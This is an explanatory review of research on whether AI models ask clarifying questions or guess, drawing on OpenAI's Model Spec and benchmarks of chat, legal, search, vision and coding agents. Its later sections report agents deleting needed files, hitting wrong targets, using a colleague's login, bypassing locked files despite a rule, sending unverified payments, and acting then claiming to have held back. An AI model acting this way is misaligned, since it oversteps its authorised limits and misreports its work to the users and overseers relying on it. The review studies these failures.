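OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has leaned towards deciding case by case whether to ask. The February 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was a guideline, the lowest of the spec's levels of authority. In the October 2025 version, context can override a guideline even without an explicit request (OpenAI, 2025). A user who says "I'm boarding, just send me something" could probably override a default of asking first.

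The October 2025 version says that asking for clarification can keep the model from pursuing the wrong goal. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask "as appropriate". It also wants the model to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. This resembles the cost-based rule, with more caution where *L* is large, but it sets no threshold for asking and does not require the model to always check first. If the model cannot follow an instruction, it should say so and follow the others where possible. OpenAI adds that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

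OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include the user's mistaken claim that a folder is empty. The October 2026 revision reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement, also lists revised guidance on controlling and communicating side effects and changes to some default behaviours. The announcement doesn't mention clarifying questions, so the 2025 wording shows how OpenAI has approached the problem but may not be the rule its models follow now.

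## Whether models ask in conversation and search

When a model only answers questions or searches the web, a wrong guess usually leads to a wrong answer rather than a more serious mistake, such as a cancelled flight. Asking the user for clarification can still be worthwhile, but models can fail to do this well in three ways. They may not notice that something is missing, they may notice and answer anyway, or they may ask a question whose answer doesn't provide the missing information.

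A user may not be able to tell whether a model failed to detect a gap in the request or detected it and guessed. A model that names only one of the two actors who voiced the snake in film versions of *The Jungle Book* may lack information about the other film. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model detects a gap and whether it asks about it.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

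Su and Cardie ran such tests on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that annotators labelled as ambiguous or clear. In one test, ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, the same models answered the questions, and a judge model recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
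|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

(The paper mostly calls the Claude models version 3.5, but one of its tables lists version 4.5.)

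The middle column weakens Su and Cardie's conclusion that models know a question is ambiguous but don't show it, although the gap between the first and last columns is large. Qwen2.5-14B called almost the same share of clear and ambiguous questions ambiguous, so it could hardly tell them apart. Even GPT-4.1, one of the best at this, called half of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification whenever it made that judgement, a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary, even though more than half of the questions in the sample were ambiguous.

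The false alarms are partly due to the labels. AmbigQA's clear questions have a single interpretation given certain Wikipedia passages, which the models didn't see in this version of the test. When GPT-4o was given the passages, it called only 36% of the clear questions ambiguous, but it also recognised fewer of the ambiguous ones (62%).

The few clarifying questions that models asked were not well targeted either. Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when given the passages. Claude Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, although a passage about one film doesn't show which film the user meant.

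The models may have disclosed their assumptions despite the low rates. A reply that names Holloway for the 1967 film and Johansson for the 2016 one makes the ambiguity clear, but it would count as a plain answer. Su and Cardie also asked the models to answer directly, which probably discouraged questions.

The judge's labels were also inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, but it labeled only 91.7% as containing just an answer. Even if all the remaining replies contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked questions less than 9% of the time.

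### Missing facts in legal questions

People without a lawyer may leave out an important fact because they don't know that it matters, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models notice such omissions. It has 58 base questions and 144 variants with something missing, covering six areas of law and 24 American jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated them. The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of missing fact, which these invented cases illustrate:

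- A switch changes the outcome. A worker asks whether a former employer can enforce a non-compete clause, but doesn't name the state. Such clauses are generally void in California and often enforceable in Florida.
- A gating fact decides whether a set of rules applies at all. A courier asks how much overtime pay a company owes, without saying whether they are an employee or an independent contractor. Federal overtime rules cover only employees, so calculating the hours is pointless until the courier's status is clear.
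- A fatal prerequisite is something without which the claim fails, however strong the rest of it is. A pedestrian hit by a city bus asks how much compensation to expect, but doesn't say whether they have notified the city. Many states set a short deadline for this, and missing it can end the case.

Ten frontier models did poorly at identifying what was missing. None scored above 0.46 on F2, a measure that resembles F1 but penalises a missed fact more heavily than a false alarm. A model that named every missing fact would score 0.50 even if five out of every six facts it listed were irrelevant. The median model found 44% of the missing facts.

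Models tended either to hedge whether or not a fact was missing, or to answer as if they knew the missing fact. None both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in decisions on benefit claims. Instructing models to withhold a decision when a critical fact was missing improved their results on incomplete cases, but also made them withhold decisions on clear ones.

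In *LexPilot* (2026), three models answered questions about Chinese civil cases that lacked essential details. They told the user about the missing details only 4.2–7.3% of the time. More often, they predicted the verdict outright (34.4–41.3%) or gave general advice without discussing the missing details (19.7–32.0%).

A model can also record many of the relevant facts without asking good questions, and can leave important questions open. In *DLawBench* (2026), models hold a consultation over several turns and then write a memo. GLM-5.1's memos mentioned 76.6% of the facts that annotators considered relevant, but the model scored only 0.360 out of 1 for asking follow-up and verification questions. It scored 0.504 for resolving the facts, which includes getting the timeline right and working out which facts have supporting evidence.

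### How an early guess spreads through a search

When an agent guesses wrong early in a long search, every later step can build on the mistake. Suppose someone asks where the actor who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* was born. An agent that picks the 2016 film will find Scarlett Johansson, who was born in New York. But if the user meant the 1967 film, the right answer is Cedartown, Georgia, where Sterling Holloway was born. The agent's later searches won't reveal the mistake, because good sources confirm both that Johansson voiced the snake and that she was born in New York.

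*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark built from chains of this kind. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 ambiguous points. The researchers created most of these by replacing a detail that fits only one person or thing with one that fits several. They kept an ambiguous point only if an agent could still carry out the later steps, so a wrong choice does not necessarily lead to a dead end that would reveal the mistake.

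At each step, the agent could search, ask or answer. A simulated user released a prepared clue in response to a suitable question. Tao and colleagues ran the tasks with and without a hint that there might be some ambiguity, and ran some models on versions with the ambiguity removed. The table shows six of the eleven models:

| Model | Solved without a hint | Solved with a hint | Solved with ambiguity removed | Questions per task, without and with a hint |
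|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% | 0.84 and 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% | 0.81 and 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | – | 0.58 and 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% | 0.64 and 1.10 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% | 0.61 and 1.10 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | – | 0.07 and 0.42 |

The best result without a hint was 43.1%. Each task has 2.2 ambiguous points on average, so even the models that asked most often left many unclarified. Removing the ambiguity roughly doubled the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek, which shows that they could usually do the research itself.

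The disadvantage of guessing grows with the number of ambiguous points. Agents got past an ambiguous point 56.5% of the time when they guessed without much searching, and 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked. Two-fifths of the tasks have three ambiguous points. If these rates applied independently at each point, an agent that always guessed without much searching would get through all three 18% of the time, compared with 81% for one that always searched and then asked.

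These rates probably overstate how much asking helps. Tao and colleagues compared the strategies on a common set of 146 ambiguous points, but the agents chose when to use each one. An agent may ask mainly when its search finds two clear candidates, and guess when it finds very little. If so, the cases where it guessed were already harder.

Surprisingly, agents that searched repeatedly before guessing succeeded only 51.9% of the time, slightly less often than those that guessed quickly. Tao and colleagues infer that the repeated searchers had noticed several candidates and were unsure which was right, but didn't ask. They may instead have kept searching because the information was hard to find. The number of searches alone can't distinguish these explanations.

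DiscoBench's measure of "ambiguity detection" also doesn't distinguish an agent that misses an ambiguity from one that notices it and picks a candidate without asking, because it credits an agent only for asking a relevant question about the ambiguous point. With the hint, the average detection score (F1) over ten models rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. An agent can still fail a whole task by missing one ambiguity.

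Asking a useful question was the easiest part. Without a hint, 75–90% of each model's questions led to progress on the task, except for MiniMax-M2.7, at 60.7%. Qwen3.6-Max had the highest rate, but it asked only about 15 questions in the whole test. Models seem to have done much better here than on QuestBench, where they often chose the wrong question in logic and planning problems. The DiscoBench tasks were easier because a single clue resolved each ambiguity and the simulated user already had that clue.

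### Asking to see a hidden object

The missing information can also be visual. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. In one of its seven tasks, blocks hide an object. The model can choose a name for the object, say that it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. A valid request produces a new image, which may show more of the object.

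The models identified the object 98.3% of the time on average when it was in plain view, but 8.2% of the time when they had to ask someone to move the blocks. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini all scored zero on the hidden objects, and their average number of requests also rounded to zero. Across the seven tasks, which included poor-quality photographs and unfinished sketches, accuracy was 79.8% with a clear image and 17.5% when the models had to ask for one.

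Part of this drop results from how De Min and colleagues chose the images. They removed those that the models identified at first sight at least a quarter of the time, so a model that never asks for a better view is bound to do badly on the rest. The low scores show that models seldom ask, but not how often this would matter with ordinary photographs.

Some small models seemed to ask more than larger ones. InternVL3-1B, for example, scored 27.1%, while InternVL3-8B scored 12.7%. To check whether the requests reflected any understanding, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful options with meaningless ones, such as "rewind the video" for a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna chose the meaningless options 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones. InternVL3-1B also kept choosing them. Both models were apparently avoiding "I do not know" without identifying what they needed to see.

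Some models passed the control. InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OV-7B seldom made requests, but they chose the meaningless options 90% and 86% less often than the useful ones, so their few requests depended on whether the action made sense. Both tended to answer "I do not know", which suggests that they often detected the problem without requesting the obvious remedy.

Hints made the models ask more, but raised accuracy only to 25.8%, no better than random choice. In 16% of cases, the models kept making requests until they ran out of turns. Showing them the earlier part of the conversation also increased requests but lowered accuracy by 7 points.

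Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, worked better. De Min and colleagues trained two small models on sketches and cropped photographs. A correct answer earned 1 and a valid request earned a fixed reward *r*, which they set at 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Wrong answers and "I do not know" earned nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* on average by answering and *r* by asking, so it should ask when

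*p* < *r*.

At *r* = 0.5, the model should ask when it is more likely to be wrong than right. At *r* = 1, it never loses by asking, even when it knows the answer.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B fit this reasoning. Its average accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4% with *r* = 0.5 and to 38.6% with *r* = 0.75. Both figures are higher than the 34.0% of o4-mini, the best untrained model. With *r* = 1, it made an average of 15.1 requests per task and rarely answered. On a task with video frames, its accuracy was 55.6% with *r* = 0.75 but 5.4% with *r* = 1. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, did not have this problem. With *r* = 1, it made 3.7 requests per task, and its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7%.

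Qwen also improved on the five tasks it had not trained on, where its average accuracy rose from 12.5% to 35.0% with *r* = 0.75. But it still identified only 13.6% of the objects behind blocks. Some of the overall gain may come from guessing instead of answering "I do not know", since a random guess among the four possible names is right a quarter of the time.

### Why models seldom ask

One possible cause is that most tests give no credit for asking a question. When *r* is zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than asking, so the incomplete questions that Huang and colleagues found in ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. Su and Cardie instructed their models to answer directly, which may also explain some of the low rates they found.

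It can't explain all the results, however. DiscoBench and ProactiveBench let models ask questions and reward useful ones, yet most models still asked too little. Benchmark scores could have influenced how developers built these models, but none of these experiments tests that.

Su and Cardie blame the rewards used in training. Developers train models to give replies that human raters find helpful, and a rater may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question. Herlihy and colleagues at Microsoft made a similar conjecture in 2024, adding that ratings of single replies may not reflect how useful a question is to the rest of the conversation. Su and Cardie did not test their explanation by training models with different rewards.

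Other studies offer some support. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites 2025 work by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer unanswerable questions. This suggests that training for correct answers can encourage guessing, although it isn't evidence about human raters. Reasoning itself isn't necessarily harmful, since Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved results on DiscoBench. De Min and colleagues' training experiment shows that rewards can make a model ask more, but not that the wrong rewards caused its original reluctance.

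Differences between models also suggest that training affects how often they ask, but the task seems to matter too. On DiscoBench, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked 12 times as many questions as Qwen3.6-Max. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked almost as many as Doubao, yet Song and colleagues found that Google's models often filled gaps silently in everyday planning tasks.

The remaining explanation is that models don't notice the gap. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports an extreme case from a Stanford study, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described images that nobody had given them. The low recall on InsufficiencyBench also fits this explanation, as does the DiscoBench finding that agents asked about factual errors in the question more often than about descriptions that fit several people or things. Unlike such a description, a factual error conflicts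 with what the agent finds.

But failing to notice ambiguity can't be the whole cause either. GPT-4.1 labeled ambiguous questions as ambiguous 24 percentage points more often than it did clear ones, so it could partly tell them apart, yet it almost never asked for clarification. The hint in DiscoBench gave models a reason to look for ambiguity without saying where it was, and with it they found many more of the ambiguous points.

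Newer models can also notice a flaw in a question and answer anyway. In one set of Yang and Wang's impossible engineering problems, Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave a total of 12 replies that didn't reject the problem. All 12 mentioned the flaw, but then repaired the problem or continued with the calculation. These results don't show what the same models do when a fact is missing. A model can try to repair an impossible load itself, but only the user knows which *Jungle Book* they meant.

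## Agents that act without asking

An agent can look up many missing facts in a file or a database, though not a fact such as the user's choice of film. It can also ask the user at any step, so it has to decide when to ask as well as whether to. Because it changes files, code or accounts based on its guesses, a wrong guess can do damage that a later correction can't repair.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like junk but holds the only copy of the access details for a live database. A careful agent deletes the two junk files and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would have passed a test that only checked whether the junk was gone.

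### How much asking helps in software repair

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AMBIG-SWE*, started from 500 reports of real software faults that human annotators had judged complete. GPT-4o condensed each report into a vaguer summary. Six models then tried to repair the faults under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original report and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets the summary and can't ask questions.
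- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user who has the full report.

Every model repaired more faults with interaction than with the summary alone, by up to 74%, but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 repaired up to 80% as many faults after asking as they did with the full report. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 61% as many, and Llama 3.1 70B repaired 54%.

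Sonnet 4's percentage is lower than Sonnet 3.5's because Sonnet 4 repairs many more faults when it has the full report, not because it used the answers worse. The paper's detailed results imply that it repaired about 45% of the faults after asking, compared with about 40% for Sonnet 3.5.

These gains came from a prompt that required the models to ask questions. Without that requirement, they usually started work immediately. Some also made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder would ask which files to change, get the answer, and then search the code for them anyway.

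In a separate test, the models had to tell complete reports from incomplete ones. Only Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5 did well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Even these scores may overstate how well they detect missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that incomplete reports by real users contain more code, error messages and half-finished sentences than the GPT-4o summaries used in the test, so a model could have recognised many of the summaries by their style without working out what was missing.

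### Finishing the task and keeping to its limits

Users usually want faults repaired, but in other tasks an agent can finish the work while breaking a rule. *AM-Bench* therefore scores completion and compliance separately and requires both for success. Its 48 tasks include setting folder permissions and transcribing audio. A run is complete if it produces the required result through the required steps, and compliant if the agent never uses forbidden data or tools.

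Each task has a full version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context and runs its tools. The averages over all 20 combinations were:

| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Successful |
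|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the request left out the constraints, agents finished as often as on the full task, but none of the finished runs complied with them. This is partly due to the design, since agents were judged on rules the request no longer stated and each task included tempting tools that reached protected data. The ambiguous version is better evidence of carelessness, because it kept part of the rule and compliance still fell to 46.6%.

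The low completion rates for missing goals also need correcting. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so an agent that sensibly asked and waited counted as not finishing. The researchers estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the full task. This raised success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints only to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about them. Even these estimates are probably too high, because they assume that an agent uses an answer as well as it would have used a complete request, which was not the case in the software repairs.

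Success depended more on the model than on the harness. Over the six reduced versions, average success ranged from 13.6% to 24.8% between models and from 16.2% to 22.2% between harnesses. The harness mattered more for how often agents asked. They asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

Neither average predicts how a particular model and harness will do together. Moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Results on complete requests were also a poor guide to results on reduced ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models on the full tasks and the two worst on the reduced ones, and correcting for unanswered questions did not change that order.

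### When the answer arrives

An agent that asks a question after 50 steps, rather than before it starts, may already have done a lot of work based on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant financial quarters, not calendar ones. In the rule that weighs asking a question against guessing wrong, the loss from a wrong guess therefore grows with every step.

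To measure this, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and switched off the agents' ability to ask. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing fact at a fixed point, in words such as "By the way, I should have mentioned". They set that point as a percentage of the steps the same model needed for the complete task. The table shows how often agents solved the tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts:

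| When the fact arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

In Gulati and colleagues' results, learning the goal after 10% of the steps added 38 points compared with never learning it, and learning it after 30% added 10. For an input, such as which data to use, the gains were 13 points and 3. The clearer difference is that the goal was worth more to begin with, since both lost about three-quarters of their early value over the same stretch. These figures show less of a contrast than the paper's conclusion, which is that a goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work while an input stays valuable until about halfway.

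They also write that any answer in the second half of the work is worse than none. That fits the results for a missing input, where agents did 8 points worse with an answer after 90% of the steps than with no answer. But when a constraint was missing in the programming tasks, agents succeeded 68% of the time if they got the rule that late and 56% if they never got it, perhaps because an agent can sometimes still change finished code to obey a rule. All these figures are rough, because some rest on as few as five combinations of task and model.

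Another 300 sessions used incomplete office tasks, and the agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through a session and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through.

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every one of these tasks was missing a detail. Some of the questions may have been unnecessary, since agents could do some of the tasks without the detail, but the 52% isn't evidence of that. The timing is more worrying, because a question about the goal halfway through a task comes too late to prevent much wasted work. Asking late can still be reasonable if the agent searches the files first and asks only when the search fails, because this spares the user every question that the files could answer.

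### Wrong targets and excessive scope

A wrong action on a live system can do much more harm than wasted work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on operations work, such as deleting old files, restarting services and rolling back releases. It scored two kinds of error separately.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old branch (a separate line of changes to a program's code). If the agent deletes a different branch, it has acted on the wrong target. If it deletes the right branch with a forced command that skips the usual safety check, when an ordinary deletion would have worked, it has exceeded the permitted scope. An agent that force-deletes the wrong branch makes both errors.

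The benchmark has 69 kinds of task, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each request, 2,208 in all, varying three things: how clearly it states the action, how clearly it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents worked without asking anyone to approve their commands. A program compared the system before and after each run, so the scores for these errors don't depend on a model judge. The table gives percentages of all runs:

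| Harness and model | Did only the intended action | Wrong target | Exceeded scope | Either error | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
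| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher rate of runs that crossed at least one boundary, 55.8–67.8%, but that range applies only to the runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, 27.0–46.3% did.

Agents did worst when the target was unclear. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of their actions were correct and 9.6% hit the wrong target. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were correct and 75.1% hit the wrong target. The agents were only slightly more cautious with these unclear requests, acting in 59.5% of runs, compared with 70.9% when the target was named. Even with a named target, 31.4% of actions went further than necessary.

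The possible damage hardly affected whether the agents asked first. They acted without asking in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. An agent that weighs the burden of asking against the harm from a wrong guess should ask more readily on shared systems, where that harm is larger.

Ji and colleagues recommend choosing a harness that makes it easy for the agent to ask questions, because Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode. But it made errors in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and the share of runs in which it did only the intended action fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. The additional questions mostly replaced correct actions and harmless trial runs, so asking more often is not enough if the agent still guesses in the cases where it is wrong.

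An agent can also overstep when the user specifies a task but not its limits. Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios of this kind. They call an action overeager if nothing in the request authorises it and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. *SNARE* (2026), which uses the same definition, describes a run in which Claude Code first read the database files it needed. It then opened a settings file outside its task and copied the live database's address into a new script.

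Qu and colleagues first tested 76 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included a block of text headed "Scope of consent", which set out what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the block raised the rate of overreach in Claude Code on all three models:

| Model | With the block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

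The effect almost disappeared in the larger set, which also varied four other features of the scenarios. GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of the scenarios there with no statement of limits and in 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers had chosen the 76 scenarios by hand, and the results on them were unstable: MiniMax's rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6% in a repeat run. A statement of limits may therefore matter a great deal in some situations, but the 17-point effect is not typical.

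The harness made a more consistent difference. GLM-4.6 overreached in 4.5% of scenarios in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, and in 12.8–13.5% in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. OpenHands still completed at least as many tasks as the others.

The paper's most striking comparison is less reliable. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of scenarios in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues report 14 critical violations for Sonnet in Claude Code, but also that 8.8% of its runs contained one, which would be 44 of 500. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the result is based on far fewer than 500 runs. The automatic scoring was also somewhat strict. Of the 50 runs that people later checked, it had flagged 25, and the reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags.

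### Seeing the problem and acting anyway

In many of these tasks, the right response is to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the sound task and holds back on the flawed one.

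Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs correct, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. The easiest flaw to detect was the lack of a necessary tool, and the hardest was conflicting evidence, with only 28% of pairs correct. Contradictory instructions were also difficult, and there the models carried out 90% of the sound tasks but held back on only 41% of the flawed ones.

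Failing a flawed task did not always mean doing harm. The runs on these tasks ended in four ways:

- In 59.9%, the agent held back and told the user.
- In 17.8%, it held back without refusing or asking, so the user might not learn why the work had stopped.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back.

The last outcome is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to look for damage. It was more common in some models, such as GPT-5.1, which did this in 10.1% of its runs on flawed tasks that involved changing something.

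Some agents acted before checking whether the whole request was possible. Seven models cancelled a user's flight and only then noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Others recognised a problem but went ahead. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing but still sent $500. Three models attempted a transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

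When the flaw became visible only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. The agent may have missed it, since a model can overlook a line in a long result. But agents that named the problem and carried on must have detected it. As in Ji and colleagues' test, the stakes made little difference. Agents held back on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved changing something and on 61.8% of those that only required a report.

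The newest models may do better. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra always stopped when a search showed two matching records, and both are more recent than any of these 17 models.

### Do simulated settings exaggerate the risk?

Agents probably overstep less often in ordinary work than in these tests. The testers put a temptation in every scenario, while most real folders contain no disguised passwords. They also switched off the prompts for users to approve each command. Real workplaces offer more context, such as a colleague's note or a naming convention, that would help an agent identify the right target. An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently, although it could as easily become more careful as less.

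The first objection is correct about frequency, as it is for tests built from gaps that a model can't fill by guessing. The missing approval prompts matter less than they seem to. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the prompts.

Agents have also caused this kind of damage in real use. In 2026, an agent working on a test system at the software company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on them. This case shows that the danger is real, but a single case can't establish how common it is.

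Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make the tests more realistic. They took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had a model simulate the user and the computer from that point. Three models each continued every session in three situations, for a total of 900 runs.

A judge model compared a sample of the continued sessions with other real ones. It picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that a model had invented from scratch. The agents said that something might be a test in only five of the 900 runs. The comparison covered only ten of the original sessions, and an agent can suspect a test without saying so, but the continued sessions were clearly more convincing than the invented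 scenarios.

Overreach in these runs was mostly mild, with about seven runs in ten getting the lowest score on a scale from 1 to 10. When an agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available, the agent used the colleague's in 1–6% of runs. These rates may understate the tendency, because some agents never came across the colleague's login.

Other kinds of overreach were common. When the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, Kimi K3 changed files in 31% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. One agent was asked whether a change was feasible and responded by making it. But many of the edits were trivial. A person who checked a sample of the flagged cases rejected nearly half, after weighting, because the agent had changed only comments or documentation.

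In the remaining situation, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be locked. The models got around the lock in 87–94% of runs. This isn't clearly overreach, since a locked file may just have the wrong settings. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the runs with a written project rule that forbade editing locked files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13% of runs. In one run, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it.

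## Teaching models to ask

The easiest way to make a model ask more questions is to tell it to, but this doesn't necessarily help it identify which requests need a question. Training can teach that distinction, as long as the reward depends on it.

### What an instruction can do

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tests several prompts on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, one asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions and GPT-4o played the user. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

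| Prompt | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Choose whether to ask | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |

The second prompt required a question, so the model always asked one. The third is a better test of the model's judgement, and with that prompt the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Prompted models also asked vague questions. In one example, the model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user only repeated that the question was about the carryforward, and the model gave a wrong figure.

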